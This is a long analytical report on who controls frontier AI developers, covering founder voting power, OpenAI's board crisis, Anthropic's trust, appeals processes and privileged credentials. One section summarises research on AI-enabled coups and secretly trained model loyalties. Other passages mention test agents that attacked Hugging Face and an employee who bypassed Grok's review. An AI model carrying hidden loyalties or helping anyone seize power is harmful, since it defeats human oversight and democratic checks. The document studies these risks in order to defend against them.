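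A board can normally dismiss a founder who holds a majority of the votes, although the founder can then replace the board. At SpaceX, only Class B holders can vote Musk out as chief executive or chair. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, told Reuters that the provision was "not common". Musk once told Tesla investors that he wanted enough control to steer that company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". SpaceX shareholders will also struggle to sue, because the company has adopted a Texas rule that requires them to hold 3 per cent of the stock between them, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing price.

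The claim that founders appoint their own overseers fits some developers better than others.

| Company | Founders' votes on ordinary matters | Who fills the board | How the chief executive could lose the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61 per cent | Zuckerberg, in effect | The board could dismiss him, but he could replace the board |
| SpaceX | Musk, about 85 per cent before the listing | Musk, in effect | Only by a vote of the Class B shares, nearly all of them his |
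| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, 50.1 per cent together | A trust fills four seats and the co-founders' votes decide the other three | The trust's four directors could dismiss him if they all agreed |
| OpenAI | No founder majority | A non-profit foundation | The board could dismiss him, as an earlier board did in 2023 |

### Who pays for a mistake

Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If the damage also exceeded the company's assets, the victims would bear the rest.

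In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings, but Meta had resisted them. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat all their proposals, although he owned roughly 13 per cent of the shares and so would bear only about $2.3 billion of the settlement. Meta's other investors had no way to make the company act sooner, though the settlement does not show that an independent board would have done so.

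This step is weaker for the worst outcomes. A founder who thought an AI system might kill everyone would know they might die too, and so would have a strong personal reason to be careful. But founders differ in how likely they think such an outcome is, and if founders alone control the decision, one of them can make it for everyone based on their own estimate.

### How much an approval is worth

Suppose one system in ten has a serious flaw, and the founders approve 98 per cent of sound systems but also 80 per cent of flawed ones, because they tend to explain away bad results. A system they approve still has about an 8.3 per cent chance of having a serious flaw. If a separate reviewer who approves 90 per cent of sound systems and 30 per cent of flawed ones approved it instead, the chance would be about 3.6 per cent. If both approved it and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance would be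 about 2.9 per cent.

These figures are invented, and a founder with unusually good judgement could outperform the reviewer. But an outsider cannot identify that founder in advance, because an overconfident founder would give the same assurances.

A founder's refusal to release a system is much better evidence than a founder's approval. A company that withholds a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, loses revenue and helps its competitors, so its concern is probably real. The argument therefore supports preventing founders from approving a system alone, but not preventing them from blocking one.

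### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business. The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what happened when the board used its power.

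On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. By the next day, investors and employees were pressing for both men to return. On 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire them to run a new research laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then threatened to follow unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. On 22 November, Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the new one.

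Altman overcame OpenAI's board without super-voting shares. The board could legally dismiss him, but the company would have been worth very little if nearly all its staff had left for Microsoft. Besides their loyalties, the staff had money at stake, because many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence about safety reviews than people often assume. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. The old board had published no finding that a particular model was dangerous, and it gave employees little explanation. With a documented safety finding, it might have kept more of their support.

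OpenAI's board had also been badly informed. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learnt of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, notes that many directors work part-time and rely on management for information. A board can't review a product before release if it doesn't know the release is coming, even if its charter gives it the power to do so.

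### The restructuring and the safety committee

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would give up control of the business. In May 2025, it decided the non-profit would keep control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The attorneys general could delay or block the plan, and OpenAI could not dismiss them or quickly hire away their staff.

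OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft's share, but kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over models. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests on safety and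 security questions.

On paper, this ended founder-only control over releases. In practice the committee has several weaknesses:

- When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The two boards were therefore mostly the same people, Altman among them.
- The committee relies heavily on OpenAI's staff for evidence, although embedded evaluators such as Transluce can now take disagreements to it directly.
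- Stopping a release does nothing about a model that nobody plans to release. To prevent the Hugging Face attack, the committee would have had to use its wider power to demand safeguards on a research model, and to know beforehand that the test environment was faulty.
- If the committee did halt a valuable product, staff could threaten to leave again.

The agreement with the attorneys general may also change. A critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it because the structure made a stock market listing difficult. That is speculation, and California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, would now be less receptive to such a request.

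### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its check before any crisis. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. The trust holds a single special Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

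As of early October 2026, the trust's appointees to Anthropic's board were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's fourth seat was empty, and the other three directors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. That one vacancy was enough to deprive the trust's appointees of a majority, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie.

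NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, even with all four of its board seats filled. It has to act through its directors. If the other three directors backed Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with a new share structure. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for investors, describes a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The share belongs to a company whose members are the seven co-founders. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can decide and Amodei cannot decide alone. In this respect, each founder has less power than Musk or Zuckerberg, although seven people who have worked together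 for years may share blind spots.

The founders' share lapses only if fewer than three of them remain at that company for 90 days in a row, and then only after a 450-day transition. Five of the seven would have to leave, and the other two would keep their majority for almost a year and a half.

Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The board's safety and risk committee, however, consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had chosen.

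### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, Anthropic's stockholders could change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust against the trustees' wishes. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the trust, says that this would take a supermajority and that the required share would rise as the technology became more powerful. It presents the power as a safeguard for investors in case the trustees behaved badly.

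The watchdog site AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the public could not see the trust's terms and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic's public certificate of incorporation didn't settle the question. In the version in force before the listing, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust therefore had to lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

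Since the listing, the founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Class E shares carry votes on a few special matters and no claim on profits.

Employees are in some ways a better choice than investors for this role. They know the company, and weighting their votes by charitable pledges favours those who have given up some of their gains. But they work for Anthropic under its founders, and at OpenAI almost the whole workforce sided with the founder against the board. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a safety dispute, Anthropic's employees could side with him too, and they would have a formal vote.

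The trust probably gives Anthropic's founders more reason for restraint than Musk has at SpaceX, since they might lose an argument with directors they did not choose. But it has not been tested in a public conflict. thezvi also thinks it looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body, which matters if its directors have to judge a technical dispute about a model.

### Google's external council

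In March 2019, Google announced a purely advisory council, the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year to discuss the ethics of the company's AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, about a week after announcing it and before it had met.

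Google's council had no power to stop a product and, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, no separately funded trust to keep it going. Google could create and end it by announcement. However, the case is poor evidence that management wanted to escape scrutiny, because the pressure to end it came from Google's own staff, who objected to one of the reviewers.

Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an ethics board for three years. The board effectively ended in June 2022, when nine of its 11 members resigned over a plan to develop Taser-equipped drones for schools. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon had announced the plan without first consulting the board. Axon paused the project after the resignations, so even an advisory board can have some influence. But the members could resign only once, and doing so left the company without its reviewers.

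### AI and seizures of power

The arguments so far concern founders who make mistakes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, considers leaders who deliberately misuse AI. People trying to seize a country have needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse to help. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group would no longer need those people's cooperation.

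The paper describes three ways this could come about. First, leaders could openly deploy AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law, for example in an army. Second, they could secretly train a loyalty to themselves into systems that other people then adopt. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next with few humans able to notice. Third, a small group could keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy to itself.

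To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers:

- write rules that forbid their AI systems to help anyone seize power illegitimately;
- have models audited for secret loyalties;
- protect models against tampering, including by senior staff;
- share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no single group has them alone.

They want governments to require developers to be more open about what their systems can do and how they use them, to insist that military AI follow the law, and to avoid depending on a single supplier.

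A founder can't usefully certify that a model has no secret loyalty to them, because a founder who had arranged such a loyalty would also deny it. Checking requires someone outside the founder's control who can see the training data. The company would also need shared control of the keys that allow changes to a model.

The scenario depends on several things that may not happen. AI systems would have to become good enough to replace whole organisations, a leader would have to want to use them this way, and colleagues, rival developers and the armed forces would have to fail to notice or stop the plot. Secret loyalties are less speculative, since researchers have already built them into the AuditBench models and detected some of these loyalties. Audits could help, though a well-resourced company might hide a loyalty better than the researchers did.

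Taking power away from founders could make the problem worse if it all went to one other body. The paper warns as much about heads of state and military officials as about company executives. A government that could order a developer to change its models in secret would be as dangerous as a founder who could do so.

### What founders may do better

Anthropic argues that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors did not found the company to make AI safe, and many would sell their shares if a long delay cut its revenue. That could put great pressure on Anthropic, which has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With a majority of the votes, the founders can postpone a profitable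 model without fear that other shareholders will outvote them. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

This is a good argument against giving the decision to shareholders, but it doesn't show that founders need protection from an independent safety body, which receives no dividends. Founders can also change their minds. The same people ran Anthropic when it pledged to pause and when it dropped that pledge. They may have had good reasons, but nobody outside the company could hold them to it. Super-voting shares don't remove commercial pressure either, because the founders themselves agreed to those purchases and suppliers will expect payment whoever has the votes.

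Founders can also decide faster. A chief executive can order a training run to stop within the hour, while part-time directors may need days to meet and understand the problem. Speed matters most when the decision is to stop, and a company can keep that advantage by letting either the founders or an independent committee halt a system, while requiring both to agree before it goes ahead. This arrangement would cause more false alarms. At the approval rates in the earlier example, it would hold up about 12 per cent of sound systems, compared with 2 per cent if the founders decided alone.

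The claim that founders know the system best is strongest for a small company where they still write the code. In a company of 5,000 people, a chief executive depends on summaries from staff, as an outside reviewer would, and may hear bad news late. An independent committee can close much of the remaining gap in knowledge if it has its own technical advisers and can question engineers without going through management.

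Fan and Nguyen would change corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. The White House Accord already includes a similar request to its signatories. Such a law would stop founders from abolishing the committee, but at a company like SpaceX the founder would still elect its members. The proposal would do more if someone else chose at least some of them, as the trust does at Anthropic, and if the founder could not remove them during a dispute.

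Boards that use their powers can still lose, as OpenAI's did, which is a reason to back them with legal authority outside the company. An employee walkout can force a board to resign, but it can't revoke a law, a court order or a regulator's power to suspend a release.

### When founders can decide alone

Suppose two founders train a small model on rented computers to sort photographs of plants. It has no connection to the internet, and only they use it. If they misjudge it, they lose some time and money. An outside review would cost more than any harm it could prevent, and requiring one would mainly stop people from starting companies. Founder-only control is defensible here, and most software begins this way.

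Having no customers is not enough by itself, as the Hugging Face attack showed. An early prototype is low-risk when its capabilities are modest and it can't affect outsiders. Any of the following changes should end the founders' right to decide alone:

- **Someone outside the company starts to use the system**, or the company puts outsiders' private data into it. Those people now bear part of the risk without having had a say.
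- **The system can act on the world**, for example by sending messages, running code on connected machines or spending money.
- **Its capabilities approach a dangerous threshold**, according to tests or to a forecast made before a large training run. At that point a thief could do serious damage with the weights, even if the company never released them.
- **The founders plan to publish the weights**, after which they could not correct a mistake.
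- **The system helps to build or supervise its successors**, because an error or a hidden loyalty could then spread to later models.

The depth of the review can still vary. When the plant model gets its first hundred customers, a competent adviser who doesn't report to the founders may be enough. A model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws needs reviewers the founders can't dismiss or overrule.

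If founders decide when their sole control should end, they could put it off indefinitely. The triggers for review should therefore be events that leave a record, such as the first customer account, the first internet connection or an order for computing power above a set size. An outsider can then check later whether the founders asked for a review in time.

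## Who should hear an appeal

When founders and outsiders disagree about whether a review came in time, someone has to settle the dispute. Under an old legal rule, nobody should judge their own case. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke ruled against London's College of Physicians, which had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence. The college kept half of such fines, and Coke objected that it was acting as both judge and party.

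Disputes over AI systems lead to three kinds of appeal. A person may challenge a decision that a company or public agency used AI to make about them, such as refusing a loan. A developer may challenge a reviewer's finding, and a reviewer may challenge a developer that withholds records or wants to cut passages from a report. In each case, the appeal is separate if the person who hears it and the person who made the decision answer to different principals.

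### What the law gives a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Under Article 22, a company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly agrees, or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. But the person who reviews the decision works for the company, and the article doesn't stop the manager of the automated system from hearing the complaint. A data protection authority or a court is separate from the company, but it mainly decides whether the company followed the law, and seldom whether, for example, someone who was refused a loan should have received it.

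Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect someone, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. The organisation that used the system to make the decision must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This explanation isn't an appeal, but it can make one possible, because an applicant who learns that the system missed her diploma knows what to correct.

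Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms in the EU, users have at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, after it removes their post, closes their account, or leaves up something they reported. The platform's own staff supervise the decisions on these complaints, which can't be fully automated. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body of their choice that a national regulator has certified as independent, though its decisions aren't binding. There are nine such bodies in eight member states, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

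Under memo M-25-21, US federal agencies must offer timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal to people harmed by high-impact uses of AI. An agency can rely on an appeal process it already has, so reviewers' separation from the agency varies. Someone who loses a disability benefit can eventually go to an administrative law judge inside the Social Security Administration, and then to a federal court, which is fully separate. The memo does not require the first human reviewer to come from another office.

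California's 2026 law on AI-only firing decisions applies before any appeal. A rule of this kind involves a person in the original decision, but that person works for the employer, so a dismissed worker who wants a hearing independent of the employer still needs a union, a labour agency or a court.

### How often appeals succeed

Appeals inside a company can correct many mistakes. *DSA appeals do they work*, a blogger's analysis of reports that platforms filed under the Digital Services Act, covers the second half of 2025. The very large platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million internal complaints they ruled on, or 39.1 per cent. The platforms compiled these figures themselves, and Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without disclosing their outcomes. A high reversal rate can also mean that the original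 decisions were careless.

Far fewer appeals go to outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one certified body's work from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the disputed content, then decides whether the platform followed its own policies. In those 12 months it received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible, and took an average of 65 days to decide.

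| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52 per cent |
| The platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63 per cent |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35 per cent |
| All disputes | About 2,900 | 59 per cent |

The published overturn rate of 59 per cent covers only disputes in which the platform sent the Centre the content. The Centre decided another 7,378 disputes for the user by default because the platform had not sent it. Counting these defaults as defeats for the platforms would raise the overturn rate to about 88 per cent. If the platforms had been right in all of these cases, the rate would be about 17 per cent.

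The rate also depends on who complains. Three civil society groups that track hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68 per cent of them. Without those disputes, the overall rate would be roughly 54 per cent. Users choose which certified body hears their dispute, so a body that often sides with users may attract more cases, just as a lenient auditor may attract more developers.

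None of these rates measures how often platforms are wrong overall. Suppose a platform closes a million accounts and makes a mistake in 2 per cent of cases. If one in ten of the wrongly treated users appeals, but only one in a thousand of the rest does, the appeal body gets 2,000 valid appeals and 980 invalid ones. An appeal body that made no mistakes would overturn 67 per cent of the decisions it reviewed, although the platform was right in 98 per cent of all cases.

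Results by subject are more informative. A Slovak group, digiQ, won 84 per cent of its reviewed disputes, mostly over posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. This suggests a specific weakness in moderating Slovak posts, which the platforms could investigate. The Centre shared the disputes from digiQ and the other two groups with the European Commission for a report on systemic risks.

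Platforms don't always carry out decisions in the user's favor. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Centre's initial funding came indirectly from Meta. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* reports that the Centre started with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which runs the content review board that Meta created and funded. Meta's Facebook and Instagram account for about 82 per cent of the Centre's eligible disputes. In disputes over content left up, the Centre ruled against Instagram more often than against any other platform, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

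Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board began taking cases in 2020. Meta placed $130 million in a trust for the Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. It can't take that money back, but the Board will eventually need more. The trust's trustees pay the members and formally appoint them. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it select the other early members. The Board has since taken the main role in choosing new members. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision Meta dislikes.

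Schuett and colleagues use Meta's Oversight Board as an example of an ethics board with binding powers. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can only make recommendations on policy, such as how Meta's automated filters should treat a certain word, but Meta must respond to them publicly. The Board initially heard cases about posts, and took its first case about a permanently disabled account in January 2026.

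The Board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals in a typical year and decides a few dozen. With 400,000 appeals and 50 decisions, for example, it would rule on one appeal in 8,000. It has overturned Meta in most cases it has decided, but it picks cases that are difficult or affect many users. Its overturn rate is therefore even weaker evidence about Meta's ordinary decisions than the Centre's is.

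Meta also re-examines the posts that the Board selects, and often reverses its own decisions before the Board rules. A separate appeal can therefore work partly by making the company look again, and Meta could re-examine more users' posts without waiting for the Board.

### One closed account, two appeals

Suppose Ana sharpens and sells kitchen knives through a social media account that earns her €400 a week. An automated system closes the account for selling weapons. The platform's rules allow kitchen knives, but the system misclassified a photo of a long carving knife as a dagger.

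Ana's first appeal goes to the team that runs the system. An employee sees her photograph, the label "weapon" and a confidence score of 96 per cent. He has a minute for each case, and his manager has promised to keep reversals low. He doesn't open her other posts, which show chopping boards and kitchens. Two days later, the platform tells her that a person has reviewed the decision and agrees with it.

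Ana then appeals to a certified outside body, which asks for the photograph and reads the platform's rule. The adjudicator has no reversal target and notices the rule's exception for kitchen knives. The body decides in her favour after 65 days, the average at Appeals Centre Europe. By then she has lost about €3,700, and the platform can still refuse to reopen her account.

The outside body might never see the photograph. Platforms sent the Centre the relevant content in fewer than 3 per cent of eligible account disputes. Some said they could not find it, and others sent only the user's profile text. According to Black Belt News Network, YouTube said in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share user data. The two have since agreed on terms, and YouTube has begun to send content. If Ana's platform sent nothing, she would probably win by default, and no one would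 have considered whether a carving knife is a weapon. The platform would have little reason to act on such a decision.

A different department of the platform could have helped Ana sooner. If its staff had their own manager, could reopen accounts and couldn't see the system's score, they might have corrected the mistake in four days, at a cost to her of about €230. That department would be less separate than the outside body, but it would already have the photograph.

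### When the reviewer defers to the machine

A confident score makes an object in an ambiguous photograph look like a weapon, and disagreeing with the score takes more work than agreeing, so the employee who rejected Ana's appeal was not necessarily lazy or dishonest. Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s called the tendency to defer to automated systems "automation bias."

Suppose 1,000 users appeal and the system was wrong in 200 of those cases. Reviewers who see the system's decision first might notice 60 of the mistakes (30 per cent), while reviewers who judge the content before seeing the decision might notice 150 (75 per cent). The first group would overturn only 6 per cent of the decisions, which the company could present as proof that its system is accurate, but a low overturn rate can also mean that reviewers are deferring to the system.

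The company can check whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding cases with known answers to the appeals queue. If it adds 50 deliberately wrong closures and the reviewers correct only 15, they are missing most of the errors. Someone outside the appeals team should choose these cases so that the team isn't testing itself.

Outside adjudicators can have automation bias too. They may defer to the AI system's score if they see it first, and if they use an AI system to summarise the case, the summary may leave out the detail that matters. METR's investigators ran a similar risk when they gave most of their Hugging Face analysis to AI agents. For some errors, hiding the score from the adjudicator may help more than sending the case to another organisation.

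### When a developer disputes a finding

A developer that appeals a reviewer's finding usually has lawyers and engineers, and more information than anyone who hears the case. It also has a fair claim to a hearing, because reviewers make mistakes and a wrong finding can keep a useful product off the market.

In Europe, a notified body that finds a high-risk system no longer meets the requirements can restrict, suspend or withdraw its certificate, and must give reasons. Article 44 of the AI Act requires an appeal procedure for such decisions but doesn't specify who should hear the appeal. If other employees of the notified body hear it, they can catch an error in the file, but pressures unrelated to the system's safety may also influence them. They have reason to uphold the decision to protect the firm's reputation, and they may want to reverse it to keep the developer as a client.

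Under the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, a very large developer that disputed a verifier's finding would first get an answer from the same verifier. It would have more formal rights if it disputed an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. According to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the bill provides for administrative review of these orders and limited court review of provisional ones, with an exception that preserves constitutional claims. Administrative review normally stays within the executive branch, so only the court would be clearly separate from the branch that issued the order.

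The newsletter argues for earlier and fuller review of any order that halts development, with the burden of explanation on the government, because investors and engineers may leave a small developer before the case ends. This is less of a concern for the companies that verifiers assess, since each has revenue above $5 billion and could probably survive a 45-day provisional order. But a court that took 65 days, the Appeals Centre's average, would rule almost three weeks after such an order expired.

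A demand for written reasons is easier to support, whatever the developer's size. Amuse on X points out that without them, neither a court nor another evaluator can test the verdict. Some details of a weapons-related finding would have to stay confidential, but a judge can read them in private.

The developer should not choose who hears the appeal. The order should normally stay in force during the appeal if releasing the model could cause irreversible harm. The delay burdens the developer, which is a good reason for a short deadline.

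Whoever hears an appeal should consider all the test results together and ask what was wrong with the first one, rather than simply allow another test. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test 30 per cent of the time by luck. If the developer can keep appealing until the model has had three attempts, and any pass counts, the model has about a 66 per cent chance of getting through.

### When a reviewer disputes a refusal

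Most outside reviewers of frontier models have no legal right to the evidence they want, so their appeals depend on a contract. OpenAI's November 2026 protocol for embedded assessments covers oversight and dispute resolution. Transluce says that in its pilot, disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

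The contact and the executives work for the company that refused the request, so they would be reviewing their own company's decision. They can still quickly settle disputes that are only misunderstandings, as many will be. The committee is more independent because it can overrule management on safety, but its members may have approved the decisions a reviewer wants to examine.

In its account, Transluce doesn't mention a deadline for an answer or a requirement that the committee give reasons. If a dispute spent two weeks each with the contact, the executives and the committee, the six-week pilot would be over before Transluce could use any records it was granted. The direct route to the committee could shorten this, provided the committee meets often enough.

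Before the review starts, OpenAI and the reviewer could agree on a neutral outsider, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, to decide whether disputed records are trade secrets. The outsider would read the records on OpenAI's premises and rule within a few days. Courts similarly inspect confidential documents in private. OpenAI would have to show its secrets to another outsider, but only the disputed ones. The outsider's fee should not depend on the ruling, and neither side should be able to dismiss the outsider during the review.

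A reviewer who loses may still be free to publish the refusal, but that doesn't produce the missing evidence.

### How much separation an appeal needs

An outside hearing for every complaint would be expensive. At €100 each, hearing the 45.3 million complaints that platforms decided in half a year would have cost about €4.5 billion. If one complaint in a thousand had gone to an outside body, the hearings would have cost about €4.5 million. In most cases, a quick internal appeal should therefore come first, with an outside hearing for people who are still dissatisfied.

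Free appeals also attract people who know they are in the wrong. A spammer with 500 closed accounts can appeal every closure, and a developer can appeal to delay an embarrassing report. The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly file baseless complaints. A refundable fee would deter some of them, but also honest users with little money. Platforms can also obstruct an appeal by withholding the evidence. Automatically restoring the account when a platform loses by default would end that tactic, but it would also restore some dangerous accounts. The appeal body would therefore need a way to make exceptions.

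Schuett and colleagues warn that staff may assess risks less thoroughly if they know an ethics board will check their work. Moderators who expect an appeal body to find their mistakes could likewise become less careful. Charging each reversal to the budget of the team that made the original decision would discourage this, as long as that team doesn't also hear the appeals.

The amount of separation can rise with the harm that a wrong decision would cause and with how hard it would be to undo. One workable scale would be:

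| Dispute | First hearing | Next hearing | During the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removed post | Another employee, who judges it before seeing the machine's verdict | An outside body, whose decision is advisory | The post stays down |
| A closed account that provides someone's income | A department with a different manager, within days | An outside body whose decision binds the platform | The account stays open unless it endangers others |
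| A dismissal or the loss of a benefit | Someone with the power to reverse it, before it takes effect | A tribunal or court | The job or benefit continues |
| A finding that blocks a model's release | A panel that the developer did not choose | A court, with a short deadline | The model stays unreleased |
| Records withheld from a reviewer | A neutral person who can read them in confidence | A regulator, if the law gives it power over access | The report marks the question as unanswered |

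Any appeals process misses people who don't complain because they don't know a machine made the decision, can't write in the language of the form or have given up. An outside body could reach them by checking a random sample of uncontested decisions. If it examined 1,000 uncontested account closures and found 20 mistakes, the platform's true error rate for such closures would probably be between about 1 and 3 per cent. That rate can't be estimated from the share of appeals that succeed.

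## Who should hold privileged credentials

A privileged credential is a key, account or approval right that lets its holder copy, change, release or shut down an AI system, or alter its logs. An employee with the right to release models can release a dangerous one that a review panel has kept off the market. An employee with the right to change a system can make a favourable review worthless, because the review covers only one version. The employee can do this without lying to the reviewer or hiding records.

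### Six powers

Standing instructions (second row of the table) are text that a developer places before every conversation to tell a chatbot how to behave.

| Power | Ordinary use | What one person could do with it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Moving a model to new machines | Give the model to people who will run it without safeguards | No |
| Changing the standing instructions | Correcting the chatbot's tone | Push a political view on every user | It can restore the text, but people have read the answers |
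| Approving a release | Launching a product | Launch a model that reviewers rejected | Yes if it hosts the model, no if it published the weights |
| Turning off safeguards | Testing what a model can do without them | Let users get help with weapons | It can switch them back on, but not take back the help |
| Editing logs | Deleting customers' private data | Hide any of the other actions | Only if someone else has a copy |
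| Shutting a system down | Stopping one that misbehaves | Cut off customers who rely on it | Usually, within hours |

These powers are more dangerous when one person holds several of them. Copying the weights normally leaves a record, but someone who can also edit the logs can delete it. If a company can separate only one power from the rest, it should be the power to edit logs.

Most uses of these powers are legitimate. OpenAI had a sound reason to turn off its hacking filters for the July test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face, because it wanted to measure what its agents could do. If turning off the filters had required consent from someone outside the testing team, that person would have had good reason to ask first for proof that the agents could not reach the internet.

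### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up racial politics in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement that someone had circumvented its existing review process for such changes.

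xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock. It was not the first time xAI had blamed its staff for Grok's behaviour, Newsday reported.

The second promise is the most important, because a review can't reliably stop bad changes if employees can skip it. Publication also helps, since thousands of outsiders can look for odd sentences. But they can't tell whether Grok runs on the published text, and an employee who gets around the review could leave the public copy unchanged. xAI could fix this by having Grok load its instructions directly from the public file. The monitoring team would notice a bad change only after users had seen the results.

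None of the three measures would restrain the head of the company. If two employees must approve every change and both can lose their jobs for refusing, the head can still get a change made.

### Dividing a sensitive action

Banks have long had one clerk enter a large payment and another release it. Security specialists call this separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive action so that no one person can both propose and approve it. It appears as control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue that American federal agencies and many companies use. Under AC-5, an organisation identifies and documents the duties it needs to separate, then sets up people's access to match.

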